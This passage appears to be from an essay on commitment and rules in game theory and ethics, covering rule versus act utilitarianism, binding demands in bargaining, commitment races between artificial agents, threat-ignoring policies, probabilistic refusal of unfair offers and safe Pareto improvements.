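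Vanberg's method would work well with language models. A researcher could let pairs of models write to each other, then give some of them a new partner that had received a similar promise from another model, and leave out the instruction to maximise. If models kept their word more often with their original partners than with new ones, that would be evidence that their own promises affected their decisions. If they treated both kinds of partner alike and cooperated no more than models that had never talked, their promises would have no effect, as the theory predicts.

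## Choosing a rule that is not the best one

The soldiers at the pass could rely on a rule that their whole army shares, such as "never leave your post", instead of exchanging promises. When choosing such a rule, the army may have good reasons to reject the one that would work best if everyone applied it perfectly.

### Theories that defeat themselves

Some theories give people aims, such as living as well as possible. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Derek Parfit called such a theory directly collectively self-defeating if, in some cases, people who all follow it successfully are certain to achieve those aims less well than if none of them had followed it. *Embracing self-defeat in normative theory* (Fullhart, 2023) illustrates this with the prisoner's dilemma. If each player follows the theory that she should do what is best for herself, both defect. Neither has made a mistake, but each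 does worse by the theory's own standard than if both had ignored it.

Unselfish people can also do better by their own standards when they all follow a different rule. Suppose two parents each believe that a parent should put her own child first. Each can give either her own child a benefit of 1 or the other's child a benefit of 2. If both follow their belief, each child gets 1. If both follow the rule "do whatever helps the children most", each child gets 2. Each parent's own child is then better off, although the rule gives that child no priority.

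She would do even better if the other parent followed the rule and she did not, since her child would then get 3. So each parent has a reason to want a rule that binds them both, but does not yet have a reason to follow it.

Fullhart denies that self-defeat is any reason to reject a theory. He imagines someone who urges each member of a commune to follow one plan while admitting that they would all do better under another. The members are unimpressed, but Fullhart thinks such advice can still be consistent, guide each person's actions and provide a standard for criticising those actions. Parfit thought that the best theory of morality, at least, could not be directly collectively self-defeating. Fullhart seems right about self-interest, because fleeing is better for each soldier. But a group choosing a rule is choosing what will happen when its members follow it, so self-defeat is a serious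 fault in such a rule.

### Harsanyi's two kinds of utilitarian

The economist John Harsanyi approached the choice of a rule as a utilitarian, judging actions by their effect on everyone's total welfare, or social utility. His *Rule Utilitarianism, Equality, and Justice* (1985) distinguishes two versions of utilitarianism. For an act utilitarian, the right action is the one with the highest expected social utility in the situation. For a rule utilitarian, it is the action required by the rule that would have the highest expected social utility if all morally motivated people followed it in similar situations.

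Act utilitarians and rule utilitarians both want to maximize social utility, but they differ about what they can vary. As Harsanyi explains in *Morality and the theory of rational behaviour* (1982), an act utilitarian chooses only his own strategy and takes everyone else's as given, even those of other act utilitarians. A rule utilitarian chooses one strategy for all rule utilitarians and takes as given only the strategies of people who are not rule utilitarians. If W is social utility and t is what those people do, he looks for the strategy s that maximizes W(s, s, …, s, t).

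In the soldiers' game the two methods give the same answer. If we can add the soldiers' payoffs together, the total is 4 if both stay, 3 if one stays and 2 if both flee. A soldier who cares only about the total stays whatever his comrade does, so two act utilitarians would hold the pass without a special rule. If his comrade were selfish, the comrade would flee, and a utilitarian of either kind would stay and die. The methods can give different answers when one person's effort is useful only if enough other people do the same.

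### A thousand voters

Harsanyi's example is a vote on an important measure. A thousand voters strongly favour it, and 800 people will vote against it, so it needs 801 votes to pass. Voting is slightly inconvenient.

If the thousand supporters are act utilitarians, each will bother to vote only if he thinks his vote will decide the result, which happens only if exactly 800 other supporters vote. Each knows this is extremely unlikely, so according to Harsanyi most stay at home and the measure fails. If the supporters are rule utilitarians, they compare only two strategies, one where they all vote and one where none do. The first has the higher social utility, so they all vote and the measure passes by 1,000 votes to 800.

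Harsanyi assumes here that the rule cannot involve chance. If it could, everyone might follow the rule "vote with probability 0.85". About 850 people would then vote, the measure would fail only about once in 80,000 times, and about 150 people would save themselves the trip.

The blog post *Consequentialism and voting* argues that Harsanyi misjudged when act utilitarians would vote. It uses the version of the example in his 1980 paper, where the measure passes only if all 1,000 supporters vote. Harsanyi thought an act utilitarian would vote only if he was reasonably sure that the other 999 would. Suppose voting costs 1 and the measure is worth 2,000 in total. If the other 999 vote, the act utilitarian's vote produces a net gain of 1,999. Otherwise, it produces a loss of 1. The act utilitarian should therefore vote if the chance that all the others will is at least 1 in 2,000.

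This standard is hard to meet. If the other 999 voters decide independently, each must be at least 99.2 per cent likely to vote. At 99 per cent each, the chance that all of them vote is only about 1 in 23,000, so an act utilitarian should stay at home.

In the version with 801 votes, a supporter who thinks each of the others has an 80 per cent chance of voting should put the chance that his own vote is decisive at about 3 per cent. He should then vote if the measure is worth more than about 32 times the inconvenience. If he thinks each has only a 50 per cent chance, his vote is practically certain to be wasted.

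So act utilitarians can succeed, but they can also get stuck with nobody voting, since each is right to stay at home if one more vote would achieve nothing. It would be better for exactly 801 people to vote than for all 1,000, because the other 199 could stay at home, but the voters have no way of deciding which 801. They all want the same result, so they face a coordination problem, as in the stag hunt. In a discussion below the post, its author is tempted to require rational agents to aim for the best equilibrium, but admits that standard decision theory doesn't require this. Harsanyi's assumption that all rule utilitarians use the same strategy fills this gap.

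Fullhart describes a similar failure with two surgeons, Slice and Patch, who can save a patient only if both come to the hospital. If only one comes, he raises the patient's hopes and makes her death worse. Each surgeon has a sick child at home who is in no danger, and each knows that the other will stay with his child. Given this, each does best to stay home too, and the patient dies.

### Why the best rule isn't "break it when that does more good"

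Harsanyi (1977), in *Rule utilitarianism and decision theory*, argues that rule utilitarianism and act utilitarianism are not equivalent. Some philosophers have thought that they must agree, because whenever breaking a rule would do more good, a better rule would seem to allow that exception, and adding all such exceptions would lead to act utilitarianism. Harsanyi attributes a thesis of this kind to Richard Brandt and David Lyons. The voting examples are part of his case against it, but he thought the more important difference lay in how a rule affects people's expectations and incentives.

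An act utilitarian breaks a promise whenever doing so would produce even slightly more good than keeping it. He counts the damage to other people's trust, but one broken promise usually does little damage. A rule utilitarian has to ask what would happen if everyone knew that people could break promises in such circumstances. People would be less sure what others would do, and less willing to work now for a reward promised for later. Harsanyi assumes that everyone would know the rule because anyone could, in principle, work out which rule was best.

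Philosophers disagree about whether trust would survive among people who decided each case by calculating the overall good. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule Consequentialism* (2003), D. H. Hodgson and John Hospers agreed with Harsanyi that it would break down, while Peter Singer and David Lewis thought it would survive. An act utilitarian has some reason to be reliable, because he counts the harm to anyone who has depended on him, but his partner must still trust him to count it correctly.

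### Does Harsanyi assume the commitment he needs?

Harsanyi compared act utilitarians to players in a non-cooperative game, who choose each move separately. He compared rule utilitarians to players in a cooperative game who are firmly committed to a joint strategy, even when some of the actions it requires would not maximize social utility on their own. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, cooperative game theory allows binding agreements. An obvious objection is that Harsanyi assumed what he needed to show, since we already know that players who can bind themselves can escape the prisoner's dilemma.

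The voting example has the same difficulty. Suppose a rule utilitarian learns that 900 others have already voted for the measure. It now has more votes than it needs, so he could stay home without harming anyone. Under Harsanyi's method, he can't consider staying home while other rule utilitarians vote, because they all follow the same strategy by definition. That definition doesn't explain why someone who knows his vote isn't needed should still vote.

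Harsanyi answered that rational argument can prove only hypothetical imperatives, which tell people what to do if they already have a certain aim, such as behaving as an impartial and sympathetic onlooker would wish. Unlike Kant, he didn't think it could show that everyone must obey morality. He didn't think this limit mattered much, because people can usefully argue about morality only if they already share some basic moral commitments.

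This is a good answer to the complaint that Harsanyi gives a selfish person no reason to follow the rule, since he never claimed to give one. It doesn't help with the late voter, who already wants what is best for everyone and can see that his vote won't contribute to it. Harsanyi's argument is more convincing as advice to people who can already rely on each other, because it helps them choose a rule, though they would still need a court or a conscience to make them keep it.

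### Choosing a second-best rule

Even people who agree on their aims may do badly if they decide each case on its merits. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives several reasons. They often don't know what the consequences will be, and finding out may take more effort than the decision is worth. They also make mistakes, especially when they are in a hurry or have something to gain. Outsiders who know they decide this way may stop trusting them. A group may therefore adopt a second-best rule even though its members know of a better one, because they would apply the better one badly or outsiders could not check that they were following it.

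Suppose a group is choosing between two rules for one-shot dilemmas with the usual payoffs. The strict rule is "always keep an agreement to cooperate". The flexible rule is "keep it unless breaking it would be better for both of you". In one case in ten, circumstances are unusual and the flexible rule gives each player 0.5 more. If everyone applied the flexible rule correctly and knew that the others did too, each player would gain 0.05 per encounter on average, so the flexible rule would be better.

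But a player can't always tell whether her partner is about to make an exception. If she suspects that he is, she defects to protect herself, and a partner who was going to cooperate gets 0 instead of 2. If this happens with probability s, he loses 2s on average. This cancels the flexible rule's gain of 0.05 when s is 2.5 per cent, so one such suspicion in every 40 encounters makes the flexible rule no better than the strict one. If he notices her suspicion in time to defect as well, he gets 1 instead of 0, and the gain disappears when s is 5 per cent.

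People can also misuse the flexible rule without anyone suspecting them. Suppose every player wrongly makes an exception for himself in a share *m* of ordinary cases. Each time, he gains 1 and his partner loses 2. Since every player sometimes breaks the agreement and is sometimes the victim, each loses *m* on average per ordinary case. Nine cases in ten are ordinary, so the flexible rule's gain disappears when 0.9*m* equals 0.05, which means players wrongly make an exception in about one ordinary case in 18.

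The strict rule avoids much of this because it is easier to check. Anyone who sees an empty post knows the soldier has broken the rule "never leave your post". Under the rule "leave only if that is better for everyone", an observer would also have to know what the soldier knew about the enemy and his comrade. The soldier could invent an excuse, or sincerely believe a bad one, and his comrade would have trouble predicting which excuses the soldier would find good enough.

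These numbers don't support a rule with no exceptions. If breaking an agreement in the unusual cases gained each player 5 instead of 0.5, the flexible rule would be worth having until suspicion reached 25 per cent. A group can also allow only exceptions that others can easily verify, such as a serious injury. Harsanyi proposed judging exceptions by weighing their direct benefits against what people would expect and do if they knew about them in advance. He thought the result would be close to traditional morality, which lets people break promises only in rather rare cases, such as when keeping them would cause excessive hardship.

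Harsanyi gave another reason for not always requiring the best action. Under a strict utilitarian standard, a person who wanted to read a novel would have to ask whether her time would be better spent looking after the poor. He thought most people value some freedom from such moral demands, so he added a term V for the value of free choice. If the best strategy produces social utility of 10 and another produces 9, the second is also permissible as long as V is at least 1. A group could therefore reasonably choose a less demanding rule that achieves a little less, even if its members could follow a stricter one.

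### Why follow the rule when breaking it is better?

Suppose a group has adopted the strict rule, and one of the unusual cases arises. Critics of rule utilitarianism say that anyone who still follows the rule is guilty of rule worship, because he accepted it for the good it does and now follows it when breaking it would do more good.

If both players can see that breaking the agreement would be better, they can release each other from it. The strict rule can allow this, and since both consent, neither has reason to suspect the other. The difficult cases are those where only one player sees that breaking it would be better, or where the two can't talk.

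A player who thinks he has found an exception may also be wrong. Suppose 10 out of 100 encounters are exceptions, and he recognises all of them but also mistakes one in ten ordinary encounters for an exception. He will then see 19 exceptions, and almost half of them, 9, will not be real. This gives him good reason to distrust his judgment, unless he is justifiably certain about the case at hand.

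Many philosophers who judge acts by their consequences are willing to break a rule when they are sure that doing so would have better results. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes their view as a partial form of rule consequentialism. They recommend that people normally decide by following rules, but hold that an act is wrong if another available act would have had better results. This avoids rule worship, but they may lose some of the trust that the strict rule was meant to secure, because people who know that they will break the rule when they feel sure enough have to guess when that will be.

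McClennen (1993), in *Rationality, Constitutions, and the Ethics of Rules*, considers the same choice for whole societies. People often gain by organising their dealings around constitutional rules, but McClennen thinks that to get the full benefit they need an "ethics of rules", that is, to treat the rules as real limits on what they may choose. In the standard theory of rational choice, a rule can only be a maxim, advice that a person drops when another act would serve her better. He argues that people who choose this way must settle for a second-best outcome.

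McClennen's complaint is about the outcome, whereas a second-best rule is one that a group chooses on purpose. The soldiers' payoffs show how the two can differ. If both soldiers treat "never leave your post" as a real limit, each gets 2. If they treat it as a maxim, both flee unless the army employs military police. If the police lower each soldier's payoff by 0.3, each gets 1.7, which is better than the 1 they get by fleeing but worse than the 2 they could have had without police.

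Economists who study constitutions usually assume the less demanding kind of person. In *The Reason of Rules and the Rule of Reason*, Kliemt (1987) describes them as assuming that people pursue their own advantage within whatever rules they have. He credits this approach with helping to explain why someone who knows she will choose expediently in each situation might still want to live under general rules that limit her choices. She wants the rules because she can predict her own behaviour and everyone else's. But if she does choose expediently each time, someone else will have to enforce them.

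McClennen proposes that she keep the rules herself, applying resolute choice to a shared rule. The same objection applies, that the benefits of reliability give her a reason to become reliable, but not to follow the rule when she is certain that breaking it would be better.

### When only some people follow the rule

The philosopher Brad Hooker imagines ten people who fall from a ship while ten others stand on deck. Each person on deck can easily throw one life jacket. If all of them follow the rule "throw one life jacket", nobody drowns. But if one person throws hers and the other nine do nothing, she has done everything the rule requires, and nine people are still in the water.

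A rule that works well when everyone follows it can endanger those who follow it among people who don't. Podgorski's *Wouldn't it be Nice?* discusses Parfit's example of pacifism. If everyone refused to use violence, the world would be peaceful, so pacifism ranks highly under a theory that evaluates rules by what would happen if everyone followed them. In the actual world, pacifists could not protect anyone from violent people.

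Pacifism with the added exception "unless someone else is violent first, and then defend yourself" ranks no higher under the theory than plain pacifism. If everyone followed the amended rule, nobody would be violent first, so the exception would never apply. For the same reason, the theory gives no grounds for rejecting a version that replaces "and then defend yourself" with "and then kill as many people as you can".

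Rule consequentialists have responded by judging rules at more realistic levels of compliance. Hooker considers what would happen if 90 per cent of people accepted a rule. Michael Ridge takes the average result over many levels of acceptance, and Parfit favours rules that do best at every level. These changes rule out pacifism, which does badly as soon as a few people are violent. They also raise new questions, such as which people accept the rule. If 90 per cent of people accept a rule that the richest tenth must give half their income to charity, the result depends heavily on whether the richest tenth are among them.

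Podgorski thinks all these repairs miss the real problem, and he imagines some devices to show why. One will produce endless happiness if everybody does a jumping jack at noon every day. Another will destroy the universe if some people do a jumping jack at noon and others don't. In fact, most people don't, so a person who does one at noon destroys the universe. Yet the rule "do a jumping jack at noon" would have the best results if everyone followed it, so the simplest form of rule consequentialism requires that person to do one.

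Judging rules at 90 per cent acceptance would not help if the first device worked only at exactly 90 per cent and the second at every level except that one. Podgorski concludes that the mistake is to decide what one person should do by looking at distant worlds, which differ from ours in ways she can't control. Her choice should not depend on what a device would do in a situation that will never arise.

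This is a strong objection to using such worlds to define right and wrong. It is weaker against a group choosing a rule for itself, because the group can consider how many of its members are likely to comply and revise the rule if it was wrong. Once the group has adopted a rule, other people's reliance on it is also a fact about the actual world. For example, a soldier doesn't have to imagine an ideal army to stay at his post if the comrade beside him is counting on him.

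Harsanyi's theory partly avoids the problem, because it takes the behaviour of people who are not rule utilitarians as given. Suppose only 700 of the 1,000 supporters in his example are rule utilitarians and the other 300 will stay at home. If all 700 voted, they would still lose to the 800 opponents, so the best rule for them is to stay at home too. If there were 850 rule utilitarians, they should all vote. Rule utilitarians therefore need to know roughly how many of them there are. Harsanyi also still assumes that they will all act the same way.

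Donald Regan dropped this last assumption in *Utilitarianism and Co-operation* (1980). On his view, which the blog post *Co-operative Utilitarianism* discusses, a person should find out who is willing to cooperate and then do her part in the best plan for that group, given what everyone else will do. If only one person on Hooker's ship is willing to help, she should keep throwing life jackets, and if two are willing, they should throw five each. This seems to me the most sensible answer to partial compliance, but it depends on knowing who will cooperate, which people on deck can see but a thousand voters who cannot communicate would have to guess.

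## Commitments in bargaining: threats, refusals and deadlock

Two soldiers choosing a rule for the mountain pass have little to disagree about, but commitment becomes more dangerous when people must also decide who gets the larger share of the gains. Suppose Soldier 1's conditional commitment device cooperates only with devices that accept a deal worth 2.5 to him and 1 to Soldier 2, while Soldier 2's device cooperates only with devices that accept the reverse. Neither device meets the other's condition, so both defect and each soldier gets 1.

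A soldier who binds himself to run gains nothing, since his comrade would run anyway. In bargaining, however, a party can gain by binding itself to be unreasonable, because the other party may then do best to give in. Dafoe and colleagues warn that some abilities that help agents cooperate are closely related to those that help them coerce each other. The ability to commit seems to be one of them.

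### Binding demands

In *The Strategy of Conflict*, Schelling illustrated the value of a binding demand with the sale of a house. The house is worth $20,000 to the buyer, who wants to pay no more than $16,000. Telling the seller that this is his limit won't help, because any buyer would say so. But suppose he makes an enforceable bet with a third party that forfeits $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000. At $17,000, the house would now cost him $22,000, more than it is worth to him. He can show the seller the bet and truthfully say that he won't pay more than $16,000.

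Before the bet, either of them could have saved the sale by giving way, but now only the seller can. If he would have taken anything above $15,000, he does best to accept $16,000.

The seller could have made the same kind of bet. Suppose he has already bet $5,000 that he won't accept less than $18,000. At any price below that he ends up with less than $13,000, so he refuses, and the buyer refuses any price above $16,000. There is no sale, though before the bets any price between $15,000 and $20,000 would have suited them both. Schelling recognised the danger that a party may commit himself to more than the other can concede.

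### Two claims to one bottle

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a bargaining game in which Claudia and Laura each claim a share of a bottle of wine. If there is enough for both claims, each gets what she claimed. If there isn't, they fight, and each gets a payoff of −1. Claiming half each is an equilibrium, but so is every other way of dividing the whole bottle, and each woman prefers divisions that give her more.

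Suppose Claudia and Laura can each irrevocably commit to claiming the whole bottle before they make their claims. Neither learns whether the other has committed until both have decided. If only Claudia commits, Laura does best to claim nothing, since a payoff of 0 is better than a fight. If neither commits, we assume they split the bottle.

| | Laura commits | Laura does not commit |
|---|---|---|
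| **Claudia commits** | −1, −1 | 1, 0 |
| **Claudia does not commit** | 0, 1 | ½, ½ |

This is a version of Chicken, a game in which two drivers speed towards each other and each hopes the other will swerve. Claudia should commit if Laura won't and hold back if Laura will. There are two equilibria in which one of them always commits and the other never does, but two strangers may have no way to decide which of them gets to commit.

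In the remaining equilibrium, both commit with the same probability x. Committing is worth (1 − x) − x, or 1 − 2x, and holding back is worth (1 − x)/2. Each is willing to randomize only if these are equal, which happens when x is one third. They then fight in one ninth of their meetings, and each gets one third on average. If neither could commit, each would get one half.

Both sides do better on average when a fight would hurt them more, because they commit less often. If each loses L in a fight instead of 1, the same calculation gives x = 1/(1 + 2L). When L is 10, each commits less than 5 per cent of the time and gets about 0.48 on average. When L is only 0.1, each commits 83 per cent of the time and gets about 0.08 on average.

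That is reassuring only if they judge each other correctly. If one person thinks the other will commit with a probability below one third, her best choice given that belief is to commit, even if the belief is wrong. Two people who both believe this about each other will therefore always fight.

### Commitment races

If commitments are visible, whoever commits first has the advantage. In Chicken, a driver who throws her steering wheel out of the window leaves the other driver no sensible choice but to swerve. Daniel Kokotajlo (2019), in *The Commitment Races problem*, thinks this could become a general problem among agents who choose acts entirely by their expected consequences and don't care how their options came about. Each of them wants to commit before the others do. He calls such agents bullies because they threaten anyone who is likely to give in and not retaliate, and cowards because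 they give in to credible threats unless they worry enough about their reputation.

Whether one agent commits "before" another depends more on what each knows than on when each acts. An agent who finds out what another has committed to, or works it out by reasoning, is like the second driver. Learning more about the world and the other agents can help her commit more wisely, but she may learn that one of them has already committed. The race to commit first therefore pushes agents to bind themselves while they still know little.

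Commitments can end badly even for agents who only want to resist bullies. Kokotajlo imagines two artificial agents that commit to punishing anyone who demands more than is fair, but use different theories of fairness. One uses John Nash's solution to the bargaining problem, which maximises the product of the two parties' gains. The other uses Ehud Kalai and Meir Smorodinsky's, which in simple cases gives each party the same fraction of its largest possible gain.

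Suppose, for example, that Claudia and Laura are dividing a bottle of wine. Claudia enjoys every glass equally, Laura gets no further pleasure after half a bottle, and neither gets anything if they can't agree. Nash's solution gives each of them half the bottle. Kalai and Smorodinsky's gives Claudia two thirds and Laura one third, so that each gets two thirds of the greatest pleasure she could have had. If Claudia has bound herself to fight for two thirds and Laura for half, they will fight, even though each wants only her share under a respectable theory.

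A delay in communication can have the same effect. *CLR's Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* (2026), published by the Center on Long-Term Risk, gives the example of two AI systems that can each bind a successor to demand 60 per cent of some resource. If each needs time to verify what the other has done, both may make the demand before either finds out. Being able to read each other's code is only a partial remedy, because it might also make aggressive commitments more credible and so more attractive, as *Individually incentivized safe Pareto improvements in open-source bargaining* points out.

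Kokotajlo argues that even intelligent agents might not foresee the disaster, because they are tempted to commit early, before they have had time to become wise. He thinks brutal threats and costly fights are fairly rare among people because people are bad at binding themselves. For example, a friend of his used to threaten, as a toddler, to hold her breath until her parents gave her candy, but she couldn't make the threat credible. A program, however, might bind itself by changing its own code. Kokotajlo is not certain that the problem is a big one.

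A 2025 blog post, *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve*, argued that a superintelligent agent could protect itself by not simulating the other agent until it had made its own commitment. Within days its author reported a potentially fatal flaw, and claimed only that the proposal might stop a small overlap between two demands from escalating into disaster. Narrowing the claim seems right to me, because two agents who refuse to look at each other before committing are in the same position as Claudia and Laura, who each committed without knowing what the other was doing and fought in a ninth of their meetings.

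### Threat-fulfillers and threat-ignorers

Parfit described much of this problem in *Reasons and Persons*. Suppose I say that I will do something unless you do as I ask. Parfit calls this a warning if doing it would be worse only for you, and a threat if it would be worse for both of us. He calls someone who always carries out her threats a threat-fulfiller.

A person gains a great deal by becoming a threat-fulfiller if everyone can read everyone else's character and the others do what is best for themselves. She can announce that she won't cooperate unless she gets the largest share, and the others will give it to her because refusing would be worse for them. She could even enslave them, as the man with the bomb on Parfit's desert island hoped to do.

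Parfit's answer is to become a threat-ignorer, like the other man on that island, whom it is pointless to threaten. He thought it would probably be best for each person in such a world to be a threat-ignorer who keeps his promises. Ignoring threats is a non-ideal rule, as the coconut example showed.

The rule also has to be in place early enough. Parfit remarks that the man with the bomb foolishly failed to threaten that he would ignore any such change in the other man's character. If he had made that threat, the change would have got them both killed.

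Suppose Laura becomes a threat-ignorer in the wine game and fights any claim to the whole bottle. She gets ½ if this deters Claudia from committing and −1 if it doesn't. If Laura were known to yield, Claudia would commit and Laura would get 0. Becoming a threat-ignorer therefore raises her expected payoff only if the chance of deterring Claudia is more than two thirds.

The blog post *How to give in to threats without incentivizing them* suggests that an agent facing someone who won't give way should consider why. She should swerve for a boulder that happened to roll onto the road, but not for a driver who committed himself to going straight because he expected her to swerve. She should also pay her rent if her landlord would otherwise evict her to let the flat to someone else, because he isn't trying to frighten her. In Parfit's terms, he is giving a warning. If everyone knows that she decides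 in this way, nobody gains by making a commitment like the driver's.

In the discussion below CLR's research agenda, its author objects that this shows only that it would be irrational to threaten someone known to have such a policy. The other agent may have committed himself earlier, expecting her to have a different policy. I think this objection succeeds. The policy removes the reason to make threats only for those who learn of it in time, and the drivers still collide if one of them doesn't.

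Another difficulty with Parfit's definition is that it also counts Laura as making a threat if she says she will refuse any offer below half, when refusing would leave both with nothing. Claudia could then ignore her on principle. To tell resistance from bullying, they need some idea of what division is fair, and they may disagree about that.

### Refusing unfair offers some of the time

Suppose Claudia proposes how to divide a sum of 1 with Laura, who can accept or refuse. If Laura refuses, neither gets anything. Laura thinks half is fair, but Claudia offers her 0.2. If Laura always accepts such offers, Claudia has good reason to make them. Always refusing would remove that reason, but it would also leave both with nothing whenever somebody makes an honest mistake.

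Laura could instead accept the offer of 0.2 with a probability just under 0.625. Claudia's expected payoff is then just under 0.8 × 0.625, or 0.5, which is what she would get for certain by offering half. More generally, Laura accepts an offer of y with a probability just under 0.5/(1 − y).

| Offer to Laura | She accepts with probability just under | Her average payoff, about | Chance of losing the whole sum, about |
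|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.83 | 0.33 | 17% |
| 0.3 | 0.71 | 0.21 | 29% |
| 0.2 | 0.625 | 0.125 | 37.5% |
| 0.1 | 0.56 | 0.06 | 44% |

Laura deliberately adopts a non-ideal rule. Once Claudia has offered 0.2, Laura gets 0.2 by accepting and nothing by refusing, so each refusal loses her 0.2. She gains from the rule only if Claudia knew about it beforehand and made a better offer because of it. A rule that involves chance is also hard to check. If Laura accepts a poor offer, Claudia can't tell whether Laura followed the dice or gave in, unless Claudia can see the dice or has watched Laura many times.

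The idea behind the rule came from a Machine Intelligence Research Institute workshop, and Eliezer Yudkowsky reported it in *Cooperating with agents with different ideas of fairness, while resisting exploitation* (2013). In his original example, which doesn't involve chance, two players face a prisoner's dilemma four times and can make binding agreements. Cooperating throughout gives each player 12, and defecting throughout gives each 8. You think 12 each is fair, while the other player thinks she should get 13 and you 11. On Yudkowsky's principle, you can accept a deal that gives her 11 and you 10. She gets less than the 12 you consider fair, so she hasn't gained by insisting on her own standard. She can accept it too, because you get less than the 11 she considers fair for you.

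*Probabilistic Negotiation*, a passage from Yudkowsky's fiction in which children learn to divide things, describes the version with chance. A child who is offered 3 out of 10 accepts with a probability somewhat below 5/7, low enough that the other child would have done better to offer 4. The teacher insists that this is not retaliation. Someone who honestly misjudges what is fair loses only a little on average, and most slightly unfair offers are still accepted.

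Even an honest disagreement is wasteful. Suppose Claudia believes that she deserves two thirds of a bottle of wine, while Laura believes in equal shares. Claudia offers one third, and Laura accepts just under three quarters of the time. On average, Claudia gets about half the bottle, Laura gets about a quarter, and the remaining quarter is lost. They would do better to follow Yudkowsky's first example, in which each gets what the other considers her fair share. Claudia would get half the bottle and Laura a third, and they would pour the remaining sixth away. Pouring wine away is odd, but Claudia still gains nothing by claiming more than half, and Laura gets more than she would by accepting at random. *Cooperative Oracles* generalises the approach to other games by giving each player a "fair set" of outcomes in which she doesn't feel exploited.

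When a refusal leads to a fight, Laura can refuse less often, because the fight also punishes Claudia. In the wine game, Laura can give in to a committed claim to everything almost three quarters of the time and still make committing worth less than ½ to Claudia. If Claudia commits anyway, Laura loses only about ¼ on average, so this rule is better than always yielding if it has more than a one in three chance of deterring Claudia. Always refusing would need more than a two in three chance. Refusing at random therefore reduces Laura's loss when she meets someone who committed too early, but doesn't remove it.

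### Making the conflict harmless

All these rules are meant to change what the parties demand. In a safe Pareto improvement, the parties keep their demands but agree in advance to replace the conflict with something less destructive. A Pareto improvement leaves nobody worse off and somebody better off. Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021), in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing*, describe two countries, Aliceland and Bobbesia, that both want a desert with oil under it. Each country's parliament leaves the decision to a commission of experts. Each commission can demand the desert or refrain, and can raise an army or send only its leader. An armed country can invade an unarmed one, which is worth 5 to the invader and −5 to the victim, so both commissions will raise armies. If both then demand the desert, a devastating war follows.

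The parliaments could give their commissions new instructions not to raise an army and to treat a clash between the two leaders as if it were as bad as the war. The commissions would then face the same payoffs as before and should bargain in the same way, but a clash would no longer do any damage. The table gives the payoffs to the countries themselves.

| | Original instructions | New instructions |
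|---|---|---|
| Both demand | −3, −3 | 1, 1 |
| Only Aliceland demands | 2, 0 | 2, 0 |
| Only Bobbesia demands | 0, 2 | 0, 2 |
| Neither demands | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |

The change can't leave either country worse off, provided the commissions make the same demands as before. The parliaments don't have to guess how likely a war is or agree on who should get the desert. If the commissions play the symmetric equilibrium, each demands the desert a quarter of the time, and the new instructions raise each country's average payoff from ¾ to 1. The change is also an improvement if they play differently, as long as war was possible. Each parliament must make its instructions conditional on the other's, or an unarmed country would face an invasion.

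Oesterheld and Conitzer need two assumptions. The first is that the commissions never choose an option that is worse than another whatever the other side does, and that removing such options doesn't change how they play. The second is that they play games with the same structure in the same way, which seems reasonable if the parliaments pay them according to the new numbers. It seems less reasonable if Alice is a patriot who cares about her country more than her pay, because she will notice that a clash no longer means war and may demand the desert more often.

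The guarantee for the new instructions also holds only relative to telling the commissions to play the original game as well as they can. Aliceland might think it could do better by publicly ordering Alice to send in the army before Bobbesia has decided anything. Oesterheld himself has written about this kind of gap in the justification.

The idea grew out of surrogate goals. According to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*, Oesterheld proposed these in unpublished work in 2016, and Tobias Baumann named them in a blog post a year later. An agent with a surrogate goal comes to care about something whose loss does no real harm, so that others will threaten that instead of what it already values. For example, a firm might come to dread losing a worthless painting to fire as much as losing its factory. An extortionist who finds the painting easier to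 burn will threaten the painting. The firm will be just as likely to pay, but if negotiations fail, it will lose only the painting.

### Would each side agree to it?

Unlike Oesterheld and Conitzer's parliaments, which have no idea how their commissions will play, most bargainers have some idea how play will go. A bargainer may then fear that willingness to settle will weaken her position. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2024) examines this problem for players who submit programs that can read each other, as in program equilibrium.

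In one example, two people must agree on a meeting time. The first slot is worth 3 to one and 1 to the other, the second is worth the reverse, and the third is worth 1 to each. If they choose different slots, they don't meet and both get 0. Each may submit a program that accepts only her favourite slot because she expects the other's program to accept it too, and then they never meet.

DiGiovanni and colleagues add a second stage to each program. A renegotiating program first works out what would happen if both programs kept to their original demands. If the result would be wasteful and both programs propose the same improvement, they carry it out. Otherwise they do what they would have done without the second stage. Here they could switch to the third slot, and each would get 1 instead of 0. A player who adds this stage loses nothing when the other yields, because her original demand still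 stands.

The argument requires each player to be certain that the other's program won't punish her for being willing to renegotiate, and will treat her program just as it would have treated her original demand alone. DiGiovanni and colleagues find such punishment implausible, since a renegotiating program behaves no worse towards others. That is a fair point about sensible opponents, but a bully might well single out players who are willing to settle.

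The players must also agree on which improvement to make, and they could disagree about that too. DiGiovanni and colleagues let each program specify a set of outcomes it would accept, depending on the other program's output, and choose an outcome from the overlap. Under similar assumptions, they prove that players have no reason to refuse a settlement that gives each of them only the least she could get in any efficient outcome. An outcome is efficient if neither player could do better without the other doing worse. In the meeting example, this minimum is 1 for each player. They also show that bargaining can still fail to get the players more than this minimum.

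The guarantee is worth less in the wine game because an efficient outcome can leave either woman with no wine, so the minimum is 0 for each. If both have committed to claiming everything, they can agree to leave the bottle unopened instead of fighting. If each still commits one third of the time, both commit in a ninth of their meetings, and replacing −1 with 0 in those meetings raises the average payoff from 1/3 to 4/9.

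But now that nobody fights, they have less reason to be cautious. Against someone who hasn't committed, committing is worth 1 and holding back only ½, while against someone who has committed, both are worth 0. Each may as well always commit, and then both get 0, less than the 1/3 they averaged when they still fought. CLR's research agenda compares this danger to moral hazard, the tendency of insured people to take more risks. People will therefore join such a scheme only if it doesn't encourage the other side to ask for more. The agenda considers two ways of making this condition precise. A party's demands might have to be the same whether or not the other side takes part, or the same whether or not she expects it to. Oesterheld and Conitzer's parliaments guard against the problem by making their commissions treat a clash as being as bad as a war.

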